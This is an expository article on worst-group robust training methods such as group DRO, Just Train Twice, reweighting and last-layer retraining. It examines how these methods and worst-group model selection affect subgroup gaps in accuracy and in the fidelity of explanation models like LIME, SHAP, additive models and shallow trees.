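# Does worst-group robust training close gaps between subgroups in accuracy and explanation quality?

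## Subgroup gaps in accuracy and in explanations

Worst-group robust training methods fit a machine-learning model to the group on which it performs worst. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over everyone. Researchers developed the worst-group methods because a model with good average results can still perform badly for one group. Some have since applied these methods to the simplified models that people use to explain a complicated model's predictions, which can also be less reliable for one group than for another. Whether such training narrows either gap depends partly on how one measures it.

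A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class. For example, it might assign a patient's hospital record to "dies in intensive care" or "survives". Most classifiers compute a score, usually a probability, and then apply a threshold, often 0.5. A subgroup, or group, is a part of the data that shares an attribute, such as sex or race, or a combination of attribute and true label, such as women who died. Average accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the true outcome, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. The performance gap is the difference between groups in accuracy or another stated metric.

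Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the data. If 95% of patients belong to a group with 92% accuracy and 5% to a group with 50%, the average is 89.9%, even though the classifier does no better than chance on the smaller group. The group with the lowest accuracy can also be the larger one. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted to a probability) to predict which people in the Adult census data earn more than 50,000 dollars. Accuracy averaged 85.3%, differed by 11.1 points between the sexes, and was 3.8 points below the average for the worse-off sex. These figures imply accuracies of about 81.5% and 92.6%, so the group with the lower accuracy must make up about two-thirds of the test data.

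### Black boxes and explanation models

A black box is a model whose predictions need explaining, because it has too many parameters for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. A common way to explain it is to train a second, simpler model that imitates it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called this second model the explanation model and defined it as any interpretable approximation of the original. A local explanation model imitates the black box near one input, so each person gets a separate one, while a global explanation model imitates it everywhere. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) explains that a decision tree with more levels and leaves imitates the black box more closely but is harder to read, whereas a simple model can fit well if it only has to cover a small region. Balagopalan and colleagues studied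 two local methods (LIME and SHAP) and two global ones (additive models and shallow trees).

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a black-box model's prediction for one input by fitting a small linear model around that input. LIME generates many altered copies of the input, for text by deleting words at random, and records the black box's prediction for each copy. It then picks a limited number of features and fits their coefficients by weighted least squares, giving more weight to copies close to the original. These coefficients are the explanation. In one example, where a model predicts that a patient has flu, sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For tabular data, Balagopalan and colleagues made 5,000 copies per person by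 adding random noise to the features. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input. A group whose members' inputs mostly fall in such regions would get worse explanations than other people.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed, divides one prediction among the features. It starts from a base value, the average prediction when no feature is known, and assigns each feature an amount so that the base value and the amounts add up to the actual prediction. Suppose the base risk is 20%, knowing only a patient's age moves the expected prediction to 30%, knowing only blood pressure moves it to 50%, and the prediction with both is 80%. Age adds 10 points if it enters first and 30 if it enters second, so it receives the mean, 20. Blood pressure adds 30 or 50, so it receives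 40, and the total is 20 + 20 + 40 = 80. This averaging over all orders comes from cooperative game theory, where the result is called the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee call the exact match at the explained input local accuracy. Because of this property, a SHAP explanation with all the features reproduces the black box's output for every person, and Balagopalan and colleagues found differences between groups only when they restricted the explanation to a subset of features, as users often do for readability.

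A generalized additive model (GAM) is a global explanation model of the form

$$\theta(\hat{y}) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $c$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, and each $f_j$ is a curve for the single feature $x_j$. The fixed link function $\theta$, such as the logit, lets a sum of any size correspond to a probability. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) explains that the curves, or shape functions, can bend freely and that a reader can plot and inspect them one at a time. To explain a black box, one trains the GAM on the black box's predictions instead of the true labels. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) does this with two kinds of curve, boosted trees and splines. No term in the formula involves more than one feature, so a GAM cannot fully reproduce a black box in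 which, say, high blood pressure matters more for older patients than for younger ones.

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests, such as whether age exceeds 60, to a leaf that holds the prediction. If the tree is shallow, a person can read all of it. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents TREPAN, an early algorithm for extracting such trees from neural networks. TREPAN queries the network for labels and always extends the branch with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in their experiments. This scoring favors branches that many inputs reach. A branch that receives 80% of inputs with 5% disagreement scores 0.04, so TREPAN extends it before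 one that receives 5% of inputs with 30% disagreement, which scores 0.015. If the inputs in the second branch come from a small group, the tree may reach its size limit before it matches the network better on that group.

### Fidelity and the fidelity gap

Fidelity is how closely an explanation model reproduces the black box's predictions, whether or not these are correct. Craven and Shavlik measured it as the percentage of test examples on which the explanatory tree and the black-box network gave the same class. On heart-disease data, the network was 84.5% accurate, the tree was 81.8% accurate, and the two agreed on 94.1% of patients. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the network alone must have been right for about 4.3% of patients and the tree alone for about 1.6%.

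An explanation model can match the black box closely but the truth poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear model to imitate the network. The linear model had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression trained on the true costs. An explanation model may also copy the black box's errors, which is why Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, insists on assessing fidelity and accuracy separately. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, reports that two models can make matching predictions without relying on the same features.

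The fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between groups, or between the worst group and the average. A fidelity gap and a performance gap can each exist without the other. Suppose a black box is right for 95% of men and 70% of women, and an explanation model agrees with it on 98% of each. The performance gap is 25 points and the fidelity gap is zero. If instead the black box is right for 90% of both, but the explanation model agrees with it on 97% of men and 80% of women, the performance gap is zero and the fidelity gap is 17 points. Real data can come close to the first case. The logistic regression on the Adult data had a performance gap of 11.1 points, but a GAM explaining it had a fidelity gap of 0.3 points. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) makes a similar point about a wider set of fairness measures, describing fair outcomes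 and fair explanations as "partially independent".

A fidelity gap matters to people who act on explanations. Zewe (2022), in *In bias we trust?*, gives the example of a law school admissions officer who uses a model to predict which applicants will pass the bar exam. If the explanations match the model less well for women, the officer could wrongly reject more women than men. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) also warns that unequal faithfulness may lead people to rely on incorrect predictions.

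Balagopalan and colleagues define fidelity over $N$ people as

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(B(x_i), E(x_i)\big),$$

where $B(x_i)$ is the black box's prediction for person $i$, $E(x_i)$ is the explanation model's prediction, and $L$ is a performance metric. If the metric is accuracy, $L$ is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. For local methods, $E$ is the separate model for that person, and the comparison uses the person's own data, not the synthetic copies. Write $F_j$ for the same quantity within group $j$, and $G$ for the number of groups. The maximum fidelity gap from average is

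$$\Delta_L = \max_j \, (F - F_j),$$

and the mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups is

$$\Delta_L^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{k<j} |F_k - F_j|,$$

which is the average absolute difference over all pairs of groups.

If an explanation model agrees with the black box for 760 of 800 men (95% fidelity) and 170 of 200 women (85%), its average fidelity is 93%. The maximum gap from average is 93 − 85 = 8 points, and the mean gap is 95 − 85 = 10 points. With only two groups, the maximum gap from average always equals the mean gap times the better-served group's share of the data, here 0.8. At the same fidelity for each group, it would be 5 points with 500 men and 500 women and 9.8 points with 980 men and 20 women, while the mean gap would stay at 10. The maximum gap from average can therefore change with the mix of people in the test data, even if each group's fidelity stays the same.

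With more groups, the mean gap can understate how badly one of them does. If four groups have 95% fidelity and a fifth, with 1% of the people, has 75%, the maximum gap from average is 19.8 points. The mean gap between pairs is only 8 points, because six of the ten pairs show no difference. Averaging over regions of the input space can also understate how poor the fit is in one region. Burger fitted local explanation models at 50 points near a classifier's decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the explanation model's probabilities and the classifier's was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to those points.

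Balagopalan and colleagues also use a signed measure, the mean residual error, which is the average of the explanation model's prediction minus the black box's. They prove that the difference between two groups in this error equals the difference between the two models' demographic parity gaps (the differences between groups in average prediction). Suppose a black box approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and its explanation model approves 48% and 38%. The residual errors are −2 points for men and +8 for women. They differ by 10 points, which is also the difference between the black box's 20-point disparity and the 10-point disparity that an auditor would find in the explanation model. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so it can be zero even when the two models often disagree about individuals.

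### Why accuracy and AUROC can disagree

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on which side of the threshold each one falls. When AUROC measures fidelity, the positive cases are those the black box classifies as positive.

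An explanation model can be less accurate for women than for men yet have a higher AUROC for women. Suppose the black box classifies half of the women as positive, and the explanation model scores those women at 0.4 and the others at 0.2. The ranking is perfect, so AUROC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the explanation model classifies every woman as negative, so its accuracy, measured as agreement with the black box, is 50%. Among the men, the black box classifies 10% as positive and the explanation model scores everyone at 0.2, which gives an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.5.

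The size of a gap can also depend on the metric. For LIME explanations of a neural network on the Adult data, Balagopalan and colleagues report a mean gap of 20.6 points in accuracy and 3.0 in AUROC. For a shallow tree that approximates a logistic regression on MIMIC, which contains intensive-care records, the gaps are 1.2 and 8.1 points. Class imbalance probably explains much of the second result. The logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of the test patients, so a tree that predicts survival for almost everyone will agree with it on nearly all patients of either sex. AUROC depends heavily on how the tree ranks the other 4%, roughly 85 people. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, lists other metrics for imbalanced data, including the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and separate fidelity scores for each class.

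### Three outcomes of a remedy

A remedy for either gap usually changes the results of several groups at once. It may improve the worst group's result, narrow the gap, or leave every group doing at least as well as before, and any of these can happen without the other two. The table starts with three groups of equal size, and the gap is the best group's result minus the worst group's. The percentages could represent accuracy or fidelity.

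| Case | Group A | Group B | Group C | Worst group better? | Gap smaller? | No group worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 80% | 70% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 98% | 78% | 71% | yes | no (27 points) | no |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 70% | no | yes (5 points) | no |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 70% | no | no (25 points) | yes |
| 4 | 85% | 80% | 78% | yes | yes (7 points) | no |
| 5 | 97% | 86% | 73% | yes | no (24 points) | yes |
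| 6 | 90% | 82% | 80% | yes | yes (10 points) | yes |

Case 2 is an example of levelling down. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5 because groups A and B lose points, while group C gains nothing. In case 5 every group gains, but someone looking only at the gap would conclude that the remedy had failed. Case 4 is harder to judge because it depends on whether an 8-point gain for group C justifies a 5-point loss for group A.

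Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge the danger of levelling down, citing work on group fairness in which attempts to equalize performance tended to leave everyone worse off. They expect a similar trade-off between the fidelity gap and overall fidelity. Where it arises, they suggest choosing the explanation model with the highest fidelity for the worst group, which is close to the aim of training for the group with the highest loss. Case 2 would fail that criterion, but case 1 would pass, with group C gaining 1 point, group B losing 2 and the gap widening by 7.

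## How worst-group and balanced training work

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 82%, and a loss of 0.8 to 45%. Accuracy is unsuitable for guiding these adjustments because it usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, for example, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) aim for the highest worst-group accuracy but train on a continuous loss. For an explanation model, the black box's predictions replace the true labels, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

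### What each objective minimizes

Let $L_g$ be a model's average loss in group $g$, which has $n_g$ of the $N$ training examples, and let $G$ be the number of groups. The objectives of standard training, balanced training and group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) are

$$J_{\text{standard}} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N} L_g, \qquad J_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} L_g, \qquad J_{\text{DRO}} = \max_{g} L_g.$$

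Standard training weights each group by its size, balanced training weights all groups equally, and group DRO counts only the group with the highest loss. The table applies these formulas to four possible models for a population with two groups, of 950 and 50 people.

| Model | Loss in group of 950 | Loss in group of 50 | Standard objective | Balanced objective | Group DRO objective | Gap in loss |
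|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |

Standard training would lead to model A, balanced training to B and group DRO to C. None of them would lead to D, which has no gap but has a higher loss for both groups than B or C. None of the three formulas includes the gap, and it shrinks from A to C only because, among these models, a lower loss for one group comes with a higher loss for the other. If a model with losses of 0.05 and 0.57 were also available, group DRO would lead to that model instead of C, even though its gap is 0.52. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this approach with fairness research that explicitly tries to equalize the loss across groups.

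### Reweighting, oversampling and subsetting

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a misleading cue, because it matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Some later papers swap the two kinds of bird when they list these counts.)

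Inverse-frequency reweighting multiplies the loss of each training example by $N/n_g$, the inverse of its group's share of the data. On Waterbirds, the weight is about 1.4 for a landbird on land and 86 for a waterbird on land. The weights in each group then add up to the same total, so minimizing the weighted loss also minimizes the balanced objective. Reweighting requires a group label for every training example but adds almost no computation. The trained model does not take the group as an input, so new cases don't need group labels.

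Oversampling achieves the same balance by drawing examples from small groups more often. For each draw, the procedure picks a group at random, with equal probability, and then an example from that group. An example can come up many times. In expectation this is equivalent to reweighting the loss, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, point out for the balancing of classes. In practice, the model sees a few images very often and misses many others. An epoch, or pass through the data, consists of 4,795 draws on Waterbirds, about 1,199 per group, so each waterbird on land comes up about 21 times. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give a formula for the expected number of distinct examples after $k$ draws from a group of $n$:

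$$n\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\right).$$

By this formula, one epoch includes only about 29% of the landbirds on land. Frequently repeating a few examples also makes overfitting more likely in long training runs.

Subsetting, or subsampling, removes examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, then trains in the standard way on the rest. Waterbirds shrinks to 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the original. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the smallest group is blond men. It shrinks from 162,770 images to 5,548. The smaller dataset makes training much faster. Idrissi and colleagues report a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for standard training. But subsetting loses the information in the discarded examples, all of which come from the larger groups. Even so, Sagawa, Raghunathan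 and colleagues found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that subsetting gave low error on minority groups in very large models, where upweighting the minority failed.

Without group labels, one can balance the classes instead, since every training example has a class label. Whether this helps a small group depends on which class it belongs to. On CelebA, blond people are the smaller class, so removing images of non-blond people until the two classes match raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, the small group of landbirds on water belongs to the larger class. Cutting that class by a factor of 3.31 reduces the group from 184 images to about 56, and LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell. They propose discarding only part of the larger class and then oversampling the smaller one. Names for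 these techniques vary, and LaBonte and colleagues use "upsampling" for what Idrissi and colleagues call "reweighting".

### Group DRO

Balanced training sets its weights in advance from the sizes of the groups, which works poorly if the group with the worst results is not small. In the Adult census data, the sex with the lower accuracy made up about two-thirds of the test set, so inverse-frequency weights would shift attention to the sex that the model already served better. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights during training according to each group's current loss. Its objective is

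$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Delta$ is the set of all non-negative group weights $q$ that add up to 1. For a fixed model, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The inner maximum therefore equals $\max_g L_g$, as in the comparison of objectives above. The weights can also represent the mix of groups that the model might meet after deployment, in which case group DRO prepares it for the least favorable mix.

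In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues solve this problem by alternating between the weights and the model. Training starts with equal weights, so the starting objective is that of balanced training. The algorithm then repeats two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta L_h(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_{g} q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

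The first update multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The second is an ordinary gradient step on the reweighted loss. The step sizes $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. For large datasets, the algorithm estimates the losses and gradients from small random samples.

Suppose two groups have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and $\eta$ is 1. The exponentials are $e^{0.2} \approx 1.221$ and $e^{0.8} \approx 2.226$. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.611 and 1.113, and dividing by their sum, 1.724, gives new weights of about 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.23 and 0.77, and after five updates the higher-loss group would have about 95% of the weight. If the model's next step instead brought both losses to 0.5, the weights would stay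 at 0.35 and 0.65, because equal losses multiply both weights by the same factor.

The step size $\eta$ determines how strongly the group weights respond to the losses. With the value Idrissi and colleagues used, 0.1, the same losses would move the weights only to 0.485 and 0.515. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that using exponential weights amounts to minimizing a smoothed version of the worst-group loss, which differs from the true maximum by at most $\log G / \eta$. In a related formulation, *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes $\eta$ as controlling how far the group weights can move from equal. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

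Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Its running time was within 5% of standard training's for the same number of epochs. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters (so that it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck), the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The loss of a neural network is not convex, but the algorithm worked well on neural networks in experiments.

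Tuning takes more effort than the algorithm itself. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so almost no loss remains in any group for the weights to act on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong regularization, meaning constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They either stopped training early or raised the penalty on large parameters to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual strength. They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups usually do worse on new data than on training data. On Waterbirds with $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. With $C = 4$, the correction was too strong, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

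Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some set of fixed group weights leads to a group DRO solution, though one would have to know those weights. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Suppose only three models are possible, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) in two groups. Group DRO would lead to the third model, whose worst-group loss is 0.6. Any fixed weighting would lead to one of the other two, because at least one of them has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less, while the third always has 0.6. The worst-off group would then have a loss of 1. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with the same worst-group losses, 0.6 for group DRO and 1 for fixed weights.

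Group DRO compares raw losses, so it may concentrate on a group that is hard to predict. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) describes patients who have had fewer or less informative tests, for whom no model could reach a low loss. Its method subtracts an estimate of each group's lowest attainable loss from that group's loss and minimizes the largest of these excess losses. If the lowest attainable losses in the example above were 0.05 and 0.75, the excess losses would be 0.15 and 0.05, and one update would give the larger weight, about 0.52, to the group with the lower raw loss. This variant takes more computation because estimating the lowest attainable losses requires training and cross-validating separate models for each group.

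How the groups are defined also matters. Liu and colleagues note that group DRO does not handle overlapping groups, as when an online comment mentions both women and Muslims. For a dataset with 16 overlapping groups, they instead trained on four, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the demographic identities.

### Just Train Twice

Group labels for a whole training set can be expensive, and Liu and colleagues designed Just Train Twice (JTT) to work without them. They first train a model in the standard way for a limited number of epochs, $T$, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies into an error set $E$. They then train a second model on all the data, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times:

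$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda$ if that example is in the error set and 1 otherwise. JTT needs no group labels in training because identifying an error takes only the model's prediction and the true label. The user keeps only the second model. If $\lambda$ is 1, the second model is trained in the standard way.

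JTT raises a group's share of the total weight only if the first model's errors are more common in that group than overall. If a group makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, and the first model's error rate is $e_g$ in that group and $e$ overall, the group's new share is

$$p_g' = p_g \, \frac{1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e_g}{1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e}.$$

If the error rate is 10% in every group, the fraction equals 1 and every group keeps its original share, however large $\lambda$ is. A group with a below-average error rate gets a smaller share.

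On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, which implies about 257 errors in all. Setting $\lambda = 50$ would raise the group's share of the training weight from 1.2% to about 14%. A larger $\lambda$ could not raise it above 19.1%, the group's share of the error set, because the second model would in effect be training on the errors alone. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, the errors were much less concentrated in the worst group. That group made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set, so JTT could at most roughly double its share of the weight.

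Two further tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that JTT works by changing the balance between groups, and that the choice of examples within a group matters little. When they replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. When they removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set, accuracy fell to 80.7%. Those images have the usual background, but they were also overrepresented among the errors because waterbirds are the rarer class.

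The length of the first training run, $T$, is critical. If it is too short, the first model makes errors of all kinds, and if it is too long, the model may memorize the training data and leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped outside that range. LaBonte and colleagues add that a standard model's worst-group accuracy can fall during training, depending on the class-balancing method, and argue that JTT may be justified only with appropriate class balancing.

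JTT also depends on keeping the error set fixed. CVaR DRO (named after conditional value at risk), an older method that also works without group labels, keeps recomputing which examples have the highest loss and trains on those. On Waterbirds, those examples at times included as few as 20% of the worst group, whereas JTT's error set always contained nearly 90%. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every 10 epochs instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% to 77.1%.

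JTT requires training two models and tuning two extra settings, $T$ and $\lambda$. Idrissi and colleagues measured 74 minutes per epoch for JTT, nearly twice as long as standard training. Balagopalan and colleagues later applied JTT to the local models that LIME fits.

### Retraining only the last layer

In a neural network classifier, the layers before the last turn an input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that standard training already produces useful features but gives too much weight to misleading ones. A network trained on Waterbirds in the standard way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the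 same network reached 93.7%, so it must have learned to recognize the birds.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore leaves the features alone and replaces only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels, keep all those from the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
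3. Compute the features of these examples with the trained network.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat with 10 different balanced samples and average the resulting weights.

The user has to tune only the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues chose this strength using half of the validation data and then refitted the layer on the full validation set. Retraining is fast because the network computes the features only once. With 1.2 million images, it took minutes on a single graphics processor. Held-out data also worked much better than reusing the training data.

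To examine why last-layer retraining works, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining brought a significant gain only when the held-out data were better balanced between groups than the training data. This suggests that the method is best understood as balanced training of one layer. Some variants avoid using group labels by balancing the classes or upweighting held-out examples that the network got wrong. Hill and colleagues conclude that these variants succeed mainly because they also improve the balance between groups.

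Last-layer retraining cannot recover information that the features lack. In tests with artificial images, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the relevant feature well unless both it was much more complex than the misleading feature and the misleading feature matched the label in every training example. Logistic regressions and the linear models that LIME fits have no hidden layers, so the last layer is the whole model and retraining it on balanced data is the same as subsetting.

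### Worst-group selection

Training produces many candidate models, because users try different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the strength of regularization) and can stop after any epoch. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters for each method on each dataset. On Waterbirds, with 360 epochs, this gives up to 18,000 candidates per method. The usual practice is to keep the candidate with the highest average accuracy on validation data, which are separate from the training and test data. Worst-group selection instead keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy and, like the training objectives, does not take into account the gap between groups. If one candidate has an average accuracy of 92% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and another has 90% and 75%, switching to worst-group selection raises worst-group accuracy by 15 points without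 any change in training.

Worst-group selection requires group labels only for the validation data. The table shows where each method uses group labels and the median minutes per epoch that Idrissi and colleagues report. Small differences in time, such as 33 versus 39 minutes, may reflect other settings.

| Method | Group labels for training? | Group labels for validation? | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
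| Standard training | no | only for worst-group selection | 39 |
| Class reweighting (by oversampling) | no | only for worst-group selection | 39 |
| Class subsetting | no | only for worst-group selection | 19 |
| Group reweighting (by oversampling) | yes | only for worst-group selection | 33 |
| Group subsetting | yes | only for worst-group selection | 5 |
| Group DRO | yes | only for worst-group selection | 39 |
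| JTT | no | in practice yes, to choose $T$ and $\lambda$ | 74 |
| Last-layer retraining | no | yes, to fit the last layer | – |

Only standard training, class balancing and, in principle, JTT can do without group labels entirely, and only if the user selects models by average accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that selecting this way lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% that standard training reached with worst-group selection.

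A small group makes the selection unreliable. If a group has 30 validation examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 7 points, so the top candidate may have scored highest by chance. In a simulation in *ShakyPrepend* (2026), choosing hyperparameters by worst-group loss improved the worst group's result with 26,000 training points per run, but with 260 it sometimes led to a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss. For JTT on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues could reduce the validation set to 119 images without harm, but worst-group accuracy fell to 76% with half as many. Sagawa and colleagues had split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation set, and they warn that selection would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

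Selection can also only choose among the models that training produces. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) applies worst-group selection to several robust training methods. One of them, which has no group DRO term in its objective, still had a worst-group accuracy of only 18.5%, with an average accuracy of 89.9%.

Worst-group selection can raise worst-group accuracy by itself. If a study changes both the training method and the selection rule, attributing the whole improvement to training could therefore overstate the effect of training. The results of Idrissi and colleagues, averaged over four benchmark datasets, show how large this error could be.

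| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, selected by average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, selected by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 54.4% | 74.1% |
| Group subsetting | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Group DRO with worst-group selection scores 22.6 points higher than standard training with the usual average selection. The training method accounts for only 7 or 8 of these points, since group DRO leads by 7.7 when both methods use average selection and by 7.0 when both use worst-group selection. The selection rule can also change the ranking of methods. JTT is slightly ahead of standard training under worst-group selection but 3.5 points behind under average selection, and group subsetting overtakes group DRO.

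*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) cites DomainBed, a benchmark for models that must work on kinds of data absent from training, which similarly showed why researchers should report the selection rule together with the learning algorithm. A fair comparison also gives each method a similar number of attempts, because a method with more settings to tune has more chances to produce a good result by luck. Idrissi and colleagues allowed every method the same 50 combinations of settings. In their 2019 comparison, Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group selection for standard training, reweighting and group DRO, and limited the search over $C$ so that group DRO would not benefit from extra tuning.

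## Theory: when worst-group training leaves groups unequal

Group DRO minimizes the highest group error, which sometimes makes group errors equal even though that is not its aim. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and each percentage point cut from B's error adds one to A's. The higher of the two errors is smallest when both are 20%, so worst-group training closes the gap. If A makes up 90% of the data, the average error rises from 12% to 20%. Among 1,000 people, there are 10 fewer errors in group B and 90 more in group A. Balanced training, which minimizes the unweighted mean of the group errors, would not favor either model because that mean is 20% for both.

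In a second example, the error floor, which is the lowest error attainable for a group with the given features, labels and class of models, is 5% for A and 20% for B, and one model reaches both floors. The highest group error cannot fall below 20%, and every model with B at 20% and A anywhere from 5% to 20% attains that minimum. A model with a 15-point gap therefore ties with a model that has no gap when they are judged by the highest error alone. Equality here requires levelling down, which means raising A's error from 5% to 20% without any benefit to B.

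### Minimax fairness and equal error

Minimax fairness is the aim of minimizing the highest group error. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) settle ties like the one above by considering only Pareto-efficient models. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other available model does better for one group without doing worse for another. Among these models, they choose the one with the lowest worst-group risk (expected loss). In the second example, only the model with errors of 5% and 20% is Pareto-efficient. Standard training would find it too, because lowering one group's error doesn't require raising the other's. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, describes such cases, where minimax methods and standard training give indistinguishable results.

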